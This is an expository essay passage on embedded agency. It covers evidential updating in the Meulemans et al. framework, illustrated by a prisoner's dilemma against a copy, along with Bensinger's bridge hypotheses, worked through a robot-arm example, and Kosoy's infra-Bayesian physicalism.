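In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) treat an agent's actions as evidence, because agents can resemble one another. If two AI systems come from the same base model, one's choice is evidence about what the other will choose. Each hypothesis is a *universe* that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent updates on both.

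They illustrate the effect with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let *c* be the agent's probability that the other player is a copy. If it isn't a copy, it cooperates half the time. If the agent's choice is no evidence about whether the other player is a copy, its options are worth

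Cooperate: *c* × 3 + (1 − *c*) × 1.5

Defect: *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 3.

It should cooperate if *c* is more than 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that marked its choice as an intervention would hold its prediction of the other player fixed and defect, even if it were certain it was facing a copy. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, but here a designer settles it by deciding how the agent updates its beliefs.

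Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential update partly because it makes such cooperation possible, and partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The second reason is weaker, because Ortega and colleagues found that models of this kind are prone to self-delusion.

A prior that gives some weight to the actual universe, with the agent in it, protects these agents against delusion. With such a prior, an agent's predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the truth with probability 1. The agent must also give every possible history a positive probability, to avoid dividing by zero when it plans. Meulemans and colleagues construct one such prior with a reflective oracle, and another with a new universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

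The convergence theorem is about the long run, and it only covers predictions of what the agent actually does and sees. Early on, an agent that has learned mostly from experts could still mistake its own guesses for theirs. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent chooses well. Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment and a version of the universal prior for which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on self-prediction after that, provably fails to converge on the best policy by its own beliefs. Like the agent on the shore, it never sees what it would do after an act that it avoids. With Meulemans and colleagues' new predictor, agents do come close to the best response to their own beliefs if they plan further and further ahead over time.

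They also show that under a universal prior, an agent and its environment are never independent. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Describing a world that contains the agent and an exact copy doesn't take another 1,000 bits, because one description can serve for both. Since shorter descriptions get more weight, the agent starts out giving extra weight to worlds that contain something like itself. The amount of extra weight depends on the programming language used to measure length.

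All these agents still know which entries in their histories are actions, because actions and percepts alternate. The joint designs let an agent learn whether its actions are independent of the rest of the world, but not which entries are its actions. An entry in a history also doesn't identify a motor or an arm.

### Which events in the world are the outputs?

Rob Bensinger argued in a series of essays, beginning with *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), that an agent needs hypotheses about how its data are connected to the physical world. AIXI's hypotheses predict its inputs directly and needn't specify which camera or circuit they come from. Bensinger thought AIXI therefore couldn't infer, from seeing falling anvils destroy other computers, that an anvil could end its own inputs.

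An agent that starts with a model of the physical world has the opposite problem. However detailed the model is, the agent can't tell from it alone which events are its own data. Bensinger's solution is a *bridge hypothesis*, which links events in the model to what the agent experiences. The agent gives simpler combinations of world and bridge a higher prior probability, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. Bensinger wrote mainly about inputs, but the same argument applies to outputs.

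Suppose a robot watches two identical arms through a camera on the ceiling and thinks each is equally likely to be its own. It tosses a coin to choose between the commands "up" and "down". Its own arm follows the command 90% of the time, and the other arm matches it by chance half the time. If the left arm matches the command and the right arm doesn't, the probability of that result is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the left arm is the robot's, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the right arm is. The probability that the left arm is its own rises to 90%, and another trial with the same result would raise it to almost 99%.

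So the robot can learn its output channel by ordinary Bayesian updating, as long as it knows what it commanded. The method fails if the other arm belongs to a robot that runs the same program, receives the same inputs and generates the same "random" numbers. Both arms then match the command equally well, and the probability stays at 1/2.

On a third bridge, the robot's output is the movement of both arms. Suppose the two arms can lift a crate worth 10 only by working together, and attempting to lift it costs 1. A robot that treats its choice as an intervention expects to lose 1 if it controls a single arm and the other stays still, and to gain 9 if it controls both. It should try if it gives the third bridge a probability above 10%. But all three bridges predict the same movements, so the robot can't work out what that probability should be by experimenting with these arms.

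Some theories have no boundary between agent and environment for a bridge to cross. In the most extreme model that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, so there is no action channel to identify. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

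Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) keeps the agent but tries to remove the bridge. One of her objections to bridges is that they make realistic hypotheses longer, because each one has to specify where in the universe the agent is. A hypothesis that puts the agent at the centre, such as that somebody is simulating its inputs, avoids this added length, so a prior that favours simplicity would favour the simulation for a bad reason.

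Kosoy's hypotheses cover both the physical world and mathematical facts, including what various programs output. In her theory, each hypothesis implies which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world's physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. The agent knows its own source code and considers what the world would be like if that code returned different actions. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each option by its worst case in the set.

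On this approach, the robot doesn't have to identify which arm is its own, because its choice matters wherever the world depends on its program. If both arms run the program, it evaluates the choice as affecting both. But the theory restricts what an agent can value: the agent can never regard running an additional computation as bad, although many people would want it to object to a simulation of somebody in pain.

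Kosoy's agent doesn't need to be told which movements are its own, but in place of the bridge it still has to know which program it is. A robot could be wrong about that if radiation had altered its memory.
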